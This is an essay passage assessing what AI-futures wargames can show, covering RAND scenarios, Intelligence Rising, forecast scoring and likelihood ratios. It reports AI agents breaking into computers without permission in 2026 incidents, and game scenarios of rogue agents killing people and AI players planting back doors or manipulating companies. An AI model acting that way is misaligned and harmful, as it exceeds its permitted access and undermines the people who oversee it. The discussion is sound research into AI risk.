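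Girven made clear that RAND never offered its scenarios as forecasts. People may still remember this one as a forecast, because AI agents did attack computers they had no permission to enter within about a year of the report's publication. Smith and colleagues chose this risk because people already regularly discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control as threats to national security, and they don't claim to have discovered it through play.

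Anthropic's four cases differ greatly from RAND's game. The agents in the game killed people and took over factories for unknown reasons, whereas the models in Anthropic's cases were carrying out tasks that people had given them. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The cases caused no known deaths and, unlike the game, did not require anyone to consider sending forces to the Taiwan Strait.

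RAND's players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI as suspects, but none of these quite fits the case of a model that follows its instructions in the wrong place. A player could have suggested that a test had gone wrong, but the second briefing would have ruled that out, because it described agents that were out of control and had no known motive.

Some of the players' requests matched later events better than the plot did. The players wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional, which is close to the question Anthropic had to investigate. They also recognised that the government would depend on private companies for information. After the real incidents, the European Commission reportedly had to ask Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks,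 Euronews reports*, October 2026). But this dependence was clear before anyone played, since companies own the models and run the tests.

The most demanding measures the players requested, such as targeted shutdowns and a private channel to Beijing, remain untested. An intrusion that a company can stop by ending a test is no evidence of whether those measures would work.

### Two Moonshots and Washington's dealings with AI companies

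In the Two Moonshots exercise, China starts a crash programme to reach AGI, and an American company that says it has done so first asks the US government for support. Predd and colleagues published the results in October 2025.

By the following summer, Washington was closely involved with the leading AI companies, but mostly in the opposite direction. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request.

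The designers correctly anticipated that the most advanced models would become a matter for the White House, but they imagined the company asking for help, whereas in 2026 the government came with restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did ask for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could discuss safety (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Players in the exercise, by contrast, often recommended investment and looser energy rules to speed up American AI.

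The players came closer with their requests for ways to check technical claims and a framework for working with AI companies. Access to models before release could serve both purposes. However, other people had been recommending government testing of AI models for years, so the exercise may only have repeated their advice. RAND also published its report on the exercise for policymakers, and if the report influenced the June order, the match partly reflects RAND's influence rather than its foresight.

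The Chinese half of the story is harder to assess because a government could keep a programme of this kind secret for years. The lack of a public announcement is therefore weak evidence that the designers were wrong.

### How to keep score

All these comparisons are flawed because they were made after the event, when someone could choose which details to match. An organiser can avoid this by writing down specific claims soon after each game, with a date by which each will prove right or wrong, and publishing the list before the earliest date. One such claim is "By 31 December 2027, the American government will own at least half of a company that trains frontier AI models", which is easy to check. A claim like "Tension between governments and AI companies will grow" is useless because almost anything would confirm it.

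Across several games, the share in which an event happens can serve as a rough probability. If the government takes over an AI company by a given date in 6 of 20 games, the forecast is 30 percent. If this never happens in 20 games, the organiser shouldn't forecast zero, since it might happen in the twenty-first. A common correction adds one to the number of games in which the event happened and two to the total number of games, which gives 1 in 22, or about 5 percent.

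The organiser also needs forecasts from similar people who didn't play. The *Brier score* is a standard way to compare the two sets of forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the games give the takeover a 30 percent chance and the non-players give it 5 percent. If it doesn't happen, the games score 0.09 and the non-players 0.0025. If it does, the games score 0.49 and the non-players about 0.90. One event is too little evidence to judge either method, so the organiser should average the scores over a few dozen claims, preferably about unrelated subjects.

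Each claim should be recorded with its source. If a rule made takeovers easy, or a die roll decided them, the 30 percent figure mostly reflects the designers' opinion. Scoring claims from the briefing, the dice and the players separately would show which source anticipated events best. The list should also include events that didn't happen in the games, such as a treaty or a large strike, because a game can mislead by leaving something out. Someone outside the project should judge which claims came true.

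Predictions drawn from scripted exercises need to be conditional, because the script supplies the crisis. RAND's players can't show that rogue agents will attack, but they can support a claim such as "if a cyberattack of unknown origin kills Americans, Washington will contact Beijing within a week". The organiser scores that claim only if such an attack happens. Many of these claims will never be tested, so exercises about milder crises, which happen more often, would build up a record of accuracy faster.

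The AI Futures Project's exercise, as run in Montréal, would be a good place to start testing games against events, because its story opens in January 2028. Every group that plays before then could record what happened in its game up to that summer. The briefing assumes that a company will have an AI that works like a remote employee in January. If that proves right, the organisers will be able to check several groups' forecasts within six months. Otherwise, most of the players' claims will be impossible to score.

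## Whether a played outcome is evidence of plausibility

In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the bloc losing the AI race attacked the leader before the leader could deploy radically transformative AI. No government has faced that decision, so nobody can check the pattern against real events. Anyone who draws a lesson from it has to justify the inference from the game to the world, which is harder for some claims than for others.

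Someone who cites a game in which a losing state attacks might mean only that such an attack is possible, because nothing known rules it out. They might mean that it is plausible, in the sense that each step could happen without anyone acting strangely, given what people know about governments and weapons. A plausible outcome can still have only a 5 percent chance, and calling the attack likely is a claim about the size of that chance. They could also name a cause, for example that losing states attack because no treaty protects their independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues come close to this causal claim when they write that agreements protecting states' autonomy are often necessary for the best outcomes.

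A single game can make a group notice a possibility, but it can't show how likely that possibility is. To show that a treaty makes an attack less likely, an organiser has to compare games with the treaty and games without it. The treaty could have this effect even if attacks are rare, for instance by cutting the chance of one from 4 percent to 1 percent.

### Levine, Schelling and Jones at RAND

In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts they sent through RAND's internal mail, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine published the exchange in 1991 as RAND's *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*.

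Levine started from the premise that a game can teach people about a crisis only as far as it resembles one. He thought games fell short because their scenarios depart from real events ("ersatz history") and their players differ from the leaders they represent ("ersatz people"). He concluded that these two faults together bias even the hypotheses that people take from a game. He also expected readers to treat a result as a confirmed policy conclusion whenever the wording allowed it. A game set in 2035, with a graduate student playing China's leader, has both faults.

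Jones answered the complaint about history by writing that an organiser can start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to last for years, and both did. He thought such games were imperfect but better than alternatives such as refighting the last war.

RAND's Day After exercises similarly add one new danger to familiar politics. This approach suits AI less well than it suited bombers and missiles, because AI may change the politics. A faster bomber didn't much change the dispute over Cyprus, but an AI system that did most of a foreign ministry's work might. The approach also doesn't address the problem that players are only stand-ins for real decision-makers.

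Schelling shifted the focus from resemblance to interaction. He defined a game as having at least two separate decision centres, none of which knows what the others are planning. These groups can misread, bluff and threaten each other. One person can't produce a real misunderstanding, and neither can a team that works together.

He compared the problem to a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist can't tell how hard the face is to find, because he put it there, so he has to show the picture to somebody else. For example, the American player in the online game of Intelligence Rising signed the treaty without noticing that China's promise not to hack was missing. An author could have invented that scene, but couldn't have judged alone how easy the omission was to miss.

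In a 1987 essay quoted at length in *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), Schelling argued more generally that a person, however clever, can't "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He conceded that games have other attractions, such as letting people try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but he saw no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't produce the insights that come from these.

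This argument strongly supports using games to find possibilities, and gives fair support to using them to check whether a plan looks as clear to a rival as it does to its author. Levine could accept it and still deny that a played result is likely, because a student may misread a treaty more or less often than a foreign ministry would.

It also covers only some AI games. RAND's exercise has a single decision centre, because its players form one committee and face a written adversary. Intelligence Rising has three decision centres instead of four when the teams playing the Chinese government and its technology company plan together at one table.

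### Rubel's conditional knowledge

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) tried to explain what games can teach if they can't predict. Rubel, a retired naval officer, chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department at the time. He counts knowledge as valid if it helps people solve problems.

He borrows a scale of uncertainty from another wargamer, John Hanley. At the low end, a navy doesn't know where a submarine is but can calculate the odds for each area of sea. At the high end is *structural indeterminacy*, where people understand important parts of the problem so poorly that they can't define what is uncertain. An AI race belongs at the high end, because nobody can yet calculate the odds that a self-improving system would obey its makers, or say with confidence which facts those odds depend on.

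Hanley considers games a loosely structured tool for loosely structured problems. Rubel adds that their results are equally loose. He calls these results "indicative", meaning that they can point to possibilities and potential links between causes and effects, but people have to use judgement before acting on them.

Although much depends on judgement, Rubel argues that the game contributes a kind of artificial history. The analyst can study it as the Prussian theorist Clausewitz studied campaigns, by establishing what happened, tracing each effect to its cause and judging the means people used. None of the events really happened, so a list of them is worthless by itself.

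How much weight the ending deserves depends on the umpire. If the players and a good set of rules determine the outcome, an analyst can work backwards from it. If umpires decide freely, they may have started from a situation the sponsor needed and worked out events that would lead to it. Rubel thinks such games can expose a flaw in a plan but can't show who would win. On this view, the attacks in Intelligence Rising are a better guide to why a losing state might strike than to whether the strike would succeed, because the facilitator decides much of the result.

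Rubel uses a large Naval War College game from 2000 to warn against misreading why a side won. The American side had to act very fast to avoid heavy losses. The game's directors pressed the small group of experts playing the national leadership for quick decisions, and the group provided them. The commanders struck first and won a crushing victory, which the official report attributed to their networked, high-speed command. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought its national leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. An AI game could go wrong in the same way if the facilitator let Congress approve a partnership with an AI company overnight, and the write-up then credited the partnership with winning the race.

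Some discoveries made in a game can be checked against outside sources, so it doesn't matter how realistic the game was. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and couldn't just expect it to arrive. Anyone can confirm this from the rules on disaster relief.

A merely plausible outcome can also be enough to justify a precaution. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff played out its plan. Rubel defends the umpires' decision to revive a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game, which historians often mock, because the sinking depended on a very lucky dice roll. In his view, the real failure was that the planners didn't even add more search flights after someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking the island. They could have added the flights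 without believing that an ambush was likely.

### Whether games only return what players believe

A more radical objection is that games produce no new information. Nobody has experience of radically transformative AI, so the players' moves and the facilitator's rulings both depend on what they believe about it. If beliefs are the only input, the organiser could have got the same information from a questionnaire.

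RAND's history lends this some support. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes its first political-military simulations, in the early 1950s, when the mathematics and social science divisions disagreed about what nuclear weapons meant for war. The mathematicians launched nuclear weapons quickly in their games, while the social scientists held back. Both groups worked for the same organisation and were studying the same weapons, so the difference must have come largely from the people and the games they designed. Laboratory experiments have a similar problem. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* asks why anyone should believe Schelling's experiments rather than Deutsch's, which led to the opposite conclusions about whether rivals can come to an understanding.

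Rubel describes how an American military body mistook belief for evidence. It collected results from many wargames and gave more weight to those that came up more often. But it was mostly recording the comments of senior experts, and the same experts kept getting invited. One person could repeat a favourite idea at every game until it counted as a well-supported finding. Rubel also doesn't count an event as a wargame if it yields nothing except what participants said. RAND's AGI exercises would probably fail that standard. They also lack consequences, one of four ingredients of a wargame that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider listed in an interview with the Hoover Institution. The other three are human players, rules and an immersive scenario.

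The objection goes too far, though, because beliefs can combine into an outcome that nobody expected. Two presidents may each expect a treaty and still end up at war after one misreads the other's troop movements. Green's forecasting experiments also weaken the objection, since acting out a dispute added something that just thinking about it did not.

Players' beliefs can be evidence too. If ten people who have worked at AI companies independently say that their old employers would deploy a risky system, they may well know something. But an organiser can count each person's opinion only once, however many games they play.

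Organisers could test how much their games add to what participants already expect. Before the first turn, every player and the facilitator would write down how they expect the story to end and give odds on ten events, such as a war over Taiwan. If the endings usually match what most players predicted, organisers could have got much the same result from a questionnaire, with less work. If the endings surprise the players but match the facilitator's forecast, the players have mostly been learning what the facilitator thinks.

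### The case for games as experiments

Political scientists have become more ambitious about games. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that researchers can use games to develop and test theories about rare events for which evidence is hard to observe. They stress games' *ecological validity*, meaning that the setting resembles the one in which people would really make the decision, which Levine had denied. In 2018, Andrew Reddie and colleagues called for a new generation of wargames designed as experiments, and the SIGNAL study of nuclear weapons is an example.

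Rubel wanted wargamers to form a "guild" to set standards for their craft. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) complain that guild-like communities have often resisted the advances of social science.

Using games as experiments to learn about real governments depends on three assumptions. Researchers must be able to change one factor while keeping everything else the same, they must run enough games to rule out luck, and players must respond to the change roughly as real leaders would. The first two are enough to show that, for example, a treaty reduces attacks in the game. Concluding that it would do the same among governments also requires the third, and running more games doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true.

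Experimental control has been a practical problem for decades. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game built to test ideas about crisis management. The game needed a system for recording play and a design that let researchers change the value of an important variable and "rerun" the game. The same players cannot strictly rerun a crisis, because they remember how it went last time, so researchers need a new group for each version.

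Replication can mean repeating a game with other players or having other people design one. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) is an example of the first kind. Its organisers ran the same crisis around the world for two years, with players from government, the military, business and universities, to compare how people from different countries and cultures behaved. Intelligence Rising has little of this variety, since nearly all its in-person games took place in Europe or the United States.

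For AI, a second design would probably be more useful than repeating the first. When designers repeat their own game, they repeat their own assumptions about chips, companies and China. If a separate team wrote new rules for the same question and its players also attacked the leader, the first team's assumptions could no longer explain the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask other teams to develop and run AI role-plays so that everyone can compare lessons.

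The premise about real leaders remains the hardest to test. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reported on three gaming experiments and compared the escalation of violence in the games with escalation in real crises. Researchers can make this comparison for nuclear confrontations because some have happened, but radically transformative AI has never been deployed, so they have no real case to compare with the games.

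### How far one result should change someone's mind

All these arguments bear on how often an outcome would appear in play if a claim about the world were true, and how often it would appear if the claim were false. A played outcome is evidence for the claim only if it would appear more often when the claim is true. Statisticians call the ratio of the first frequency to the second the *likelihood ratio*, and it determines how far the result should move anyone's belief.

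Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI companies would secretly break an agreement to pause, and then hears that a company broke one in a game. They expect this outcome in 80 percent of games if real companies would cheat, and still in 70 percent if they wouldn't, because the scoring rewards cheating and the players enjoy it.

Imagine 100 cases in which they know only that much. The claim is true in 20 of them, and the game produces a broken agreement in 16 of those. It is false in the other 80, and the game produces a broken agreement in 56 of those. The claim is therefore true in 16 of the 72 cases with a broken agreement, or about 22 percent, so four hours of play have raised their belief by about two percentage points.

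A better game might produce broken agreements in only 20 percent of the cases where the claim is false. The 80 false cases would then produce 16 broken agreements, the same number as the true cases, and belief in the claim would rise to 50 percent.

| Broken agreements in play if the claim is true | Broken agreements in play if it is false | Belief after a game with one | Belief after a game without one |
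|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 22% | 14% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

In the first row, a game in which the company keeps its word changes belief more than one in which it cheats. When a game pushes players hard towards one result, the exceptions provide most of the information, and organisers who write up only the typical sessions leave that information out.

The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI-futures game. Organisers could at least estimate how often their games produce outcomes that didn't happen in reality. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. An organiser could disguise that decision and give it to ten groups. If seven released the model at once, that would suggest that the game makes companies seem more reckless than they are. A dozen such cases would give a rough estimate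 of that rate.

### Repetition and absence

Weak evidence would add up if games were independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use the result of one game to help guess the result of the next. In that case, with rates of 80 and 70 percent, ten games in a row with a broken agreement would raise belief from 20 percent to about 49 percent.

Games with the same scoring and the same facilitators don't provide independent evidence that an outcome is plausible. If players cheat in the first game because cheating wins points, they will cheat in later games for the same reason, so a tenth game adds almost nothing.

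Rubel advises against attaching any significance to how often something happens across different games. His example is a type of warship that sinks in two games. In one, the organisers wanted to know whether the ship could survive near the coast. In the other, they were testing communications, and the umpires sank ships to see how players reported the losses. The same problem arises in AI games. Players steal AI models in many sessions of Intelligence Rising, but in one version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, China had stolen the leading model before play began. Counting these thefts together would mix players' decisions with part of the starting scenario. Rubel makes an exception for games designed to be analysed together, and the 43 games of Intelligence Rising are closer to that, since their core rules stayed the same.

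An event's absence from the games is harder to interpret. If an event occurred in none of the 43 games, and the games were independent, its chance of occurring in each game would be below about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An event with a 7 percent chance per game would be absent from all 43 games a little under 5 percent of the time (0.93 to the power of 43).

But the games shared designers and facilitators, so in the worst case the sessions amount to one independent trial per facilitator. The limit then rises to about 63 percent, because an event with that probability would still fail to occur in all three trials 5 percent of the time. The correct limit is presumably between 7 and 63 percent, but the records are too thin to narrow the range.

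Both limits apply to the chance that the event would occur in another session of the game with similar rules, players and facilitators. If the rules forbid an action, or nobody thinks of it, it will never happen in the game, however likely it is in the real world.

Daniel Kokotajlo defended *AI 2027* partly by pointing out that no AI in his wargames had planted a back door, let a competitor steal a copy of it or manipulated company politics. That may only be because his players lacked imagination. He also argued, more convincingly, that the first two tactics seemed risky for the AI.

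If the roughly 25 exercises behind the scenario were independent, each tactic that never appeared in them would have less than about an 11 percent chance of appearing in a given game. That estimate applies to people playing an AI for an afternoon, not to an actual AI. Schelling remarked that a person can't list the things that would never occur to them, and the same is true of a group of twelve.

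The organiser can easily separate Kokotajlo's two explanations by giving the AI's player a card that describes the three tactics and asking for a decision on each. If players consistently reject the back door as too dangerous, its absence from earlier games is a reason to think it is a poor tactic. If they adopt it eagerly, the earlier players hadn't thought of it.

### Why no team waited

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered the choice.

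The result is only that no team with a finished system put off the final decision out of fear. Players did sometimes agree to stop earlier, and the same article says that pausing development before anyone reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators thought such caution perhaps less realistic. In the online game, China's player spent years checking a system before deploying it. Either that session wasn't one of the 43, or the facilitators didn't count the checking as a delay.

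It is also unclear how dangerous the systems were, because the article doesn't give the odds that teams faced when they turned down the chance to wait. Companies often neglected safety until the end and then hurried to fill the gaps, which improved their odds on the final roll. A team with a 30 percent chance of success would be gambling with everyone's lives by going ahead, while a team with a 90 percent chance and a rival close behind might reasonably do so.

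A game was hardly necessary to show that companies could deploy despite their fears. Whether the result supports a stronger claim depends on how often players would refuse to wait even if real developers would agree to wait. Several features of the game affect that rate.

| Feature of the game | Likely effect on players | Counterpart in the world |
|---|---|---|
| A team can win by deploying safely | Deploy | Profit and power, which may tempt people more than a score does |
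| The system is often ready only on the last turn | Deploy, since waiting means never finding out | No last turn, though a rival can create a deadline |
| Failure ends a story | Deploy | Failure could kill the people who decide |
| Two or three people usually make up a team | Deploy, since few people can object | Boards, safety staff, regulators and courts |
| Many players already worry about AI | Wait, unless they play companies as recklessly as they fear companies are | Leaders whose views differ widely |
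| The facilitator asks whether they want to wait | Wait | Perhaps nobody asks |

Rubel observed that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake and nobody has to plan for what happens after the last move. Both reasons apply fully to a team deciding whether to switch on an AI in the final ten minutes of a game.

The best argument that the outcome is plausible comes from the players' backgrounds, but it would be persuasive only if they had been deciding as themselves. If people who study AI risk won't wait even when someone invites them to, executives with fortunes at stake may be even less willing. But the players were playing companies, and someone who believes that AI companies are reckless may think that playing one well means taking the risk.

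The record of forty games without a delay is weaker evidence than it seems that real developers would deploy, because rules that gave players little reason to wait could also produce it. Suppose the scoring and the last turn influence teams so strongly that they deploy in 99 percent of games if real developers would deploy, and in 98 percent if real developers would wait. Forty games without a delay would then happen 67 percent of the time in the first case and 45 percent of the time in the second. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely would now put the chance that real developers would deploy at 60 percent, and lower after allowing for the shared facilitators.

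AI companies held models back in 2026, which might seem to contradict the games. OpenAI's limited release and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models followed government requests or orders, but Anthropic has also chosen to restrict access itself. In November it released one underlying model in two forms, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

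These examples show that a company can hold something back despite competition, but they are weak evidence about the decision a team faces in Intelligence Rising. Anthropic limited what customers could do with a model that it had already built and was selling. It gave up some sales but not its competitive position. A team in the game has to decide whether to switch on a system that might escape everyone's control, while a rival may be about to do the same. A company willing to take that risk could easily also restrict a model that helps hackers. The US government's part in the other two cases suggests that the game should let the government forbid a deployment, as well as letting the company postpone one.

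A more informative version of the game would have the system ready by the middle of the session, without telling players how many turns remained. The organiser would tell some teams that the system had a 30 percent chance of being safe and others that it had a 90 percent chance. The nearest rival would be one turn behind in half the games and far behind in the rest. If teams deployed at 30 percent even when the rival was far behind, they would probably be treating the decision as a game. If they deployed only when the rival was close, competition would be the most likely reason, at least for these players.
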